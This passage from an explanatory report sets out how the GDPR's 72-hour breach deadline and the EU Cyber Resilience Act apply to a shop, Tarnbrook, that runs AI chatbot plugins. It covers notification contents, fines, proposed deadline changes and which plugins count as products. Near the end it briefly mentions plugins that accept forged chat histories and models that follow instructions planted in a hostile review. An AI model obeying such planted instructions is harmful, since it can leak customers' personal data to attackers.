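The 72 hours begin when the shop is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. Suppose a customer reports a strange answer on Monday at 9 a.m. Tarnbrook must start investigating promptly, but it may do so briefly before it counts as aware. At 2 p.m. a developer finds the customer's address in a request to an unknown server, so the deadline is Thursday at 2 p.m. A shop can't delay the deadline by not keeping logs or not looking for breaches, since the EDPB expects companies to have measures for detecting them.

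The notification describes what happened, roughly how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences, what the shop is doing about it, and whom the authority can contact. The shop can send approximate numbers first and the rest later. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, the shop must also tell them directly. Failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

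A plugin company or model provider that handles the data on the shop's behalf must tell the shop about a breach without undue delay, and the shop normally counts as aware once it has been told. The law doesn't set a deadline in hours for this notice, so the contract should.

The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. The proposal was not yet law on 20 August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. A shop should plan for 72 hours unless it has confirmed that the change is in force.

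### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers chatbot plugins

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for digital products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix being available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

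Whether a plugin's maker has these duties depends mainly on where the plugin runs. The Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems. It excludes software that users only access remotely, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. Of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied, the seven WordPress plugins run on the website's own server, while the other ten work through the plugin company's server.

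| Software | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Paid plugin that the shop installs on its server | probably |
| Free open-source plugin with no business behind it | generally not |
| Chat on a plugin company's server, displayed on the shop's page | probably not |
| Tarnbrook's own chat on its website | generally not |
| Tarnbrook's phone app with the order assistant in it | probably |

The last row is easy to overlook. An app that customers install is a product, and remote software that the app needs for one of its functions can count as part of that product. If Tarnbrook offers its chat in such an app, it could have to report as a manufacturer, even though the same chat on its website falls outside the law. A hosted chat may also come within the law if the plugin company supplies a component for the shop to install.

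Free plugins need checking too. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that free open-source software can count as commercial if its maker uses it to make money from other products or requires personal data for purposes beyond security and compatibility. Patchstack's *EU's Cyber Resilience Act* says without qualification that WordPress plugin developers must comply. This claim is broader than the guidance, and Patchstack is a security vendor with an interest in the subject.

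A report is due only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, so a researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger the duty. A plugin that accepts forged chat histories has a vulnerability in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether a plugin has one because its model followed instructions in a hostile review, since every current model does so occasionally.

A shop that only uses someone else's plugin has no duty to report under the CRA, but the plugin maker's report doesn't replace any report the shop must make under the GDPR. Tarnbrook's contract therefore requires the maker to tell the shop about an exploited flaw within 24 hours, the same deadline as for the maker's first report to the authorities.
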